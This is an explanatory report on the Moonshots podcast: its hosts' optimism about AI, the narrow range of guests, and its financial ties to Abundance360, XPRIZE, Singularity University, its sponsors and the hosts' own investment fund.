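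The notes to these episodes list the speakers but not which side each took. The best guide to the hosts' views is their argument in March about Anthropic's abandoned safety pledge. Alexander Wissner-Gross trusts competition between labs, which is hard to reconcile with asking them all to stop, whereas Blundin wants quick public rules, which is compatible with a slowdown. Salim Ismail doubts both companies and institutions, a position close to Gawdat's in 2024, and it is unclear what he would recommend.

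Events have since weakened Gawdat's claim that slowing down is impossible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But backing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and fear and greed are still good reasons to expect a company to keep going if it suspects its rivals will.

The choice of guests limits these discussions. The notes for the nineteen episodes from #214 to #221 and #281 to #291 list ten guests. Nearly all are founders, chief executives or investors, and none is introduced as an AI safety researcher. In #288 the hosts discussed a researcher's warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", but the only guest was Mostaque, by then the founder of the company Intelligent Internet.

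This pattern is older than the news panel. In November 2024 Diamandis released a conference discussion (#127) that included about fifteen minutes on the danger of superintelligence. The seven speakers included TikTok's chief executive, senior figures from Alphabet and Nvidia, and the investor Ben Horowitz. Diamandis has also invited Hinton and Harris, who have serious worries about AI, but both appeared at his own summit and neither has a regular place on the panel.

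Some guests have questioned the industry on other grounds. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has written in favour of US-China cooperation, appeared on episode #281 to discuss the AI race and whether the industry was in a $1.7 trillion bubble.

### The case for optimism

The hosts defend their optimism as a way of getting things done. The invitation to Moonshots LIVE, the September 2026 event in Los Angeles, includes the line "Optimism here is a decision, not a feeling" and defines optimism as believing that problems are solvable and being willing to solve them. The organisers blame a "failure of imagination" for the ruined cities in popular stories about the future, and argue that inventions often appear in fiction decades before anyone builds them. They offered $5.5 million in prizes for filmmakers and builders with more hopeful ideas.

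The panel had made a similar case at the Abundance Summit in March, when it promoted a Future Vision XPRIZE as an alternative to dystopian stories. Diamandis also made a similar point with his doomsday AI in 2023, that people are afraid partly because of what they read and watch.

This is reasonable advice for an inventor, since few people would start a difficult project if they were sure it would fail. It is less useful for judging how dangerous AI is, because no evidence can count against a decision to be optimistic. It also doesn't address Harris's concern, because more hopeful films about the future wouldn't make the AI biology tutor he describes any less capable of helping with a bioweapon.

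The listener who complained in 2025 that the panel lived in a bubble had a different objection, that the hosts were out of touch. The hosts did at least discuss evidence for this in #248, in April 2026, when they went through the findings of public distrust in Stanford's annual AI Index, then talked about physical attacks, bans on data centres and the effect of AI on young people's jobs. According to the episode summary, they emphasised entrepreneurship when discussing jobs, much as Diamandis did when he launched the podcast. That may help young people who want to start a company, but most people looking for a first job want to be hired.

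## How is the podcast tied to Diamandis's other ventures?

Diamandis's other ventures supply *Moonshots* with guests and recordings, and the podcast advertises them in return. Its closest tie is to Abundance360, whose yearly summit has produced episodes since the show's first winter. Its next closest is to XPRIZE, especially since XPRIZE held the finals of two competitions at the podcast's live event in September 2026. Sponsors and the hosts' investments matter more for judging the show's coverage of AI but are harder to trace.

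### Abundance360 and its summit

Abundance360 has more than 600 members, mostly founders, entrepreneurs and investors. They get regular workshops, monthly forums and a quarterly question session with Diamandis. The price depends mainly on how a member attends the Abundance Summit, which will next take place in Los Angeles from 7 to 11 March 2027. Abundance360's *Abundance Application* lists the 2026–27 prices, and its *Abundance Waitlist Application* lists those from spring 2026.

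| Tier | Spring 2026 | 2026–27 | Summit attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $11,000 | $12,500 | Online |
| Fellow | $25,000 | $27,500 | In person |
| Patron | $50,000 | $55,000 | In person, with an extra day and private lunches with Diamandis and the speakers |

A Fellow now pays $15,000 more than a Partner, mostly for a place in the room.

Podcast listeners get some of the same sessions free. Astro Teller's two episodes, #24 and #25, came from the 2022 summit, although Diamandis didn't release them until early 2023. He used the summit much more that spring, releasing six episodes from the 2023 meeting in March and April. A seventh, a conversation with the technology investor Gilman Louie on AI and global conflict, followed in July (#54). These seven were among the twenty episodes from #35 to #54. The 2024 meeting supplied at least three more, including the AI panel in #97.

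This was a practical way to run an interview show because dozens of well-known people were already in one place, and Diamandis was going to interview many of them on stage anyway.

The Abundance Summit still provided interviews for the podcast in 2026. Diamandis released his conversation with Elon Musk within days, and sessions with Eric Schmidt, Uber's chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi and David Sinclair also became episodes. By then the co-hosts were taking part, with Dave Blundin helping to interview Schmidt and Salim Ismail helping with Khosrowshahi. Excluding the co-hosts, at least ten of the 2026 speakers listed in Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2027* have also been guests on the podcast.

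Diamandis, the three Mates and Emad Mostaque recorded episode #238 in front of the members at the summit in March 2026, and episodes around that time promoted the summit's livestream. The show notes also regularly link to A360.

A360 members pay for access to the speakers, and the podcast later releases some of the sessions for free, which probably helps promote the programme to potential members. Neither A360 nor PHD Ventures has published how many members first heard of the programme on the podcast, so the value of that promotion is unknown.

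The arrangement may also affect the interviews. Diamandis has a reason to be gentle with famous guests, because he needs them to come back to an event that he sells for up to $55,000 a year. A host with only a podcast also wants guests to return, but has less to lose if one doesn't.

### XPRIZE on the podcast

Anousheh Ansari, the chief executive of XPRIZE, appeared in episodes 42 and 122. Her family funded the $10 million prize for private spaceflight that made XPRIZE famous when a team won it in 2004. She flew to the International Space Station two years later.

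Ansari is an obvious guest for a podcast about ambitious projects, but in those episodes Diamandis was interviewing the person who runs the charity he founded. The episodes explain well what XPRIZE is trying to do, but they are a poor source on which of its prizes have disappointed. Blundin is also a member of the foundation's board.

The Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for hopeful science fiction films, shows how the ventures work together. When the competition opened in March, Fortune (2026) reported that Diamandis was tired of doomsday stories such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Ansari helped to announce it on stage at the Abundance Summit, the podcast's panel promoted it the same month, and the final took place at Moonshots LIVE. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, which set out the rules, called the event the "Moonshot Gathering", but by August it had taken the podcast's name and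 appeared as "Moonshots Live" in XPRIZE's *BUILD WITH GEMINI* (2026).

Entrants made a three-minute trailer or short film using any tools they liked, including AI. Google backed the prize, and the talent company Range Media Partners agreed to help turn the winning idea into a feature film.

The second competition, the Build with Gemini XPRIZE, gave entrants 90 days to build a business with Google's AI tools. XPRIZE launched it at Google's developer conference on 19 May, with categories that included education, small business services and access to finance (XPRIZE, 2026). The organisers treated revenue as evidence that a product worked.

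### What happened at Moonshots LIVE

The organisers planned the event for 1,500 people in downtown Los Angeles on 25 September 2026. The top five entrants in each competition would pitch to judges, and the hosts would teach between pitches. Three August episodes of the podcast, #281 to #283, urged listeners to apply before the seats sold out.

The organisers advertised Moonshots LIVE as application-only, with every seat "approved by hand", but in the same invitation they told readers of the visual effects magazine *befores & afters* that they were already approved and could skip the application. The 1,500 figure is the number of seats on offer, and the organisers don't appear to have published how many people came.

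The event did produce two winners:

- **Future Vision.** Jeff Synthesized, an independent filmmaker, won with *The Gifted*, which he developed alone. It is about an 11-year-old boy who uses code to recreate his dead mother's voice and personality, and whose creation ends up quietly looking after the whole town. The competition had more than 2,500 entries.
- **Build with Gemini.** Lucas Martinic took first place with Polyfork. XPRIZE (2026) announced that the winners had learned the result live on stage.

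Google's *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026) publicised the film three days later. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a news item based on Google's post, the winner receives $100,000 and $2.5 million in production funding. The advertised first prize in the other competition was $500,000. The organisers promised these sums, but there is no public record yet of what they have paid.

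The advertised total of $5.5 million doesn't quite add up. It combined $2 million for Build with Gemini with a figure of "$3.5M+" for Future Vision. But the itemised Future Vision prizes came to only $3.1 million:

| Future Vision prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Production funding for the winner | $2.5 million |
| Cash for the winner | $100,000 |
| Four runners-up, $100,000 each | $400,000 |
| Ten smaller prizes, $10,000 each | $100,000 |
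| Total | $3.1 million |

That makes $5.1 million for the two competitions. XPRIZE had promised to announce additional prizes, which may explain the missing $400,000.

The $2.5 million is for making a film, so the winner can't simply keep it, and it is unlikely to have been paid in one day. Without it, the itemised prizes for both competitions total about $2.6 million.

Accounts of the production money also differ. The event's organisers called it a grant, whereas Braden Kelley's *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a blog post about the finalists, calls it an equity investment. The difference matters to the filmmaker because an investor, unlike the giver of a grant, normally takes a share of a film's earnings. The invitation is ambiguous. It promises a grant, but it also says the public will be able to invest in the film "alongside us" through a crowdfunding platform, with a goal of raising at least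 another $1 million.

Diamandis hosted the day but sensibly did not judge either competition. The judging panels, however, were not fully independent of the organisers. Ansari was a judge for Build with Gemini, which her own foundation ran. Google backed both competitions and had an employee on each panel. Its judge for Build with Gemini, Logan Kilpatrick, leads one of the products entrants could use. The film panel also included outsiders such as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Neal Stephenson. Sponsors often help to choose the winners of contests they pay for, but this makes the results weaker evidence of merit than a fully independent jury's would be.

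### Singularity University

Kurzweil, who co-founded Singularity University, became a returning guest on the podcast, and Ismail, the university's first executive director, became a co-host.

The university itself gets less attention on the show. The notes to episodes #281 to #291 mention it in Diamandis's biography, but the links under his name lead to XPRIZE and A360, not the university. It has no equivalent of Moonshots LIVE, and its courses have not led to a series of episodes as the summit has.

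Singularity University's main role is now behind the scenes. A360 describes itself as the university's "top program", curated and led by Diamandis. The university's member site hosts the summit recordings. Its *2026 Abundance Summit* includes the conversations with Schmidt and Khosrowshahi, the Future Vision announcement and the live podcast recording. It also includes a workshop on OpenClaw, and one of the teachers was Max Song, a member of PHD Ventures' staff.

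This tie is less apparent to listeners than the other two. It is stronger formally, because A360 is a Singularity University programme and recommending one is to some extent recommending the other.

### Sponsors and the hosts' fund

Three companies advertise in the notes to all eleven episodes from #281 to #291: Google, the AI coding company Blitzy, and Fountain Life, which sells memberships for health testing. Google's advert offers a guide to making media with AI and identifies the company only by its link.

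Diamandis is executive chairman of Fountain Life. The notes describe him as the founder of XPRIZE, Singularity University, Zero Gravity and A360, but don't mention that position. They include an invitation to book a call with Fountain Life "to add healthy decades to your life", but no evidence for that promise. Fountain Life's chief medical officer, Dawn Mussallem, was among the speakers at the 2026 summit.

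Blitzy's founders, Brian Elliott and Sid Pardeshi, were on the same list of speakers. Blitzy uses thousands of AI agents to write and test software for large businesses, so it is a natural subject for a programme about AI. It also pays to sponsor the podcast, so listeners cannot easily tell how much attention the hosts would have given it without the sponsorship.

It isn't clear whether Blundin's firm, Link Ventures, has invested in Blitzy. His summit biography lists Mercor and Farsight AI as examples of the firm's investments, and the show notes don't list any. If Link owns part of Blitzy, the adverts are promoting a co-host's investment, and listeners ought to know.

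Diamandis and Blundin have a more direct interest in a fund they run together. Four of the eleven episodes (#282, #284, #285 and #286) included an invitation to "Apply to Dave's and my new fund", with a link to a Link Ventures page. The invitation could be aimed at investors or at founders seeking investment, but in either case the podcast is helping two of its hosts find business.

The other two hosts are also investors. Ismail is a partner in Exponential Venture Capital, and Alexander Wissner-Gross has founded, advised or invested in more than 40 technology companies. All four hosts therefore have a financial interest in the success of technology companies, whose prospects they discuss for several hours a week.

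Google may be the hardest case because it sponsors the podcast, backed both competitions at Moonshots LIVE and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the panel assesses in most episodes. None of this proves that the hosts go easy on Google or talk up companies they own. In March, for example, Blundin corrected Nvidia's trillion-dollar figure, deflating a claim that would have pleased investors. A proper test would require comparing the hosts' holdings with what they said about each company.

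### What the show notes disclose

The notes to those episodes end with a disclaimer that the opinions of Diamandis and the guests "do not constitute Financial, Medical, or Legal advice". This warns listeners not to buy shares or change their treatment because of something they heard, but it doesn't disclose ownership interests.

The notes for Moonshots disclose the sponsors' offers and the co-hosts' main jobs, including Blundin's at Link Ventures and Ismail's at his fund. The advert for the joint fund makes clear whose it is. A careful reader can work out that the panel is mostly investors, but can't learn which companies they have invested in or how large the stakes are.

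For a few weeks, in episodes #281, #282, #284 and #285, the notes listed the adverts under the heading "My companies". That fits Fountain Life and the fund, but the list also includes an offer from Google, which is not Diamandis's company, so the heading doesn't show whether he has a stake in Blitzy. From #286 the notes used the usual "This episode is brought to you by", which in that episode also covered the fund.

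In 2023 Diamandis answered doubts about the adverts differently. "I only endorse products and services I personally use", he wrote above an offer from the mattress-cover company Eight Sleep, in the notes collected in *Moonshots and Mindsets with Peter Diamandis*. The notes for episodes #281 to #291 don't include this sentence, although he may still follow the rule.

The rule is reasonable for a mattress cover, because Diamandis can at least say whether it is comfortable if he sleeps on one. It is much less useful for a venture fund, or for software that large companies buy to rewrite their code. It also doesn't resolve the conflict of interest at Fountain Life, whose chairman could use the service every year, sincerely believe in it and still benefit from every membership the podcast helps to sell.
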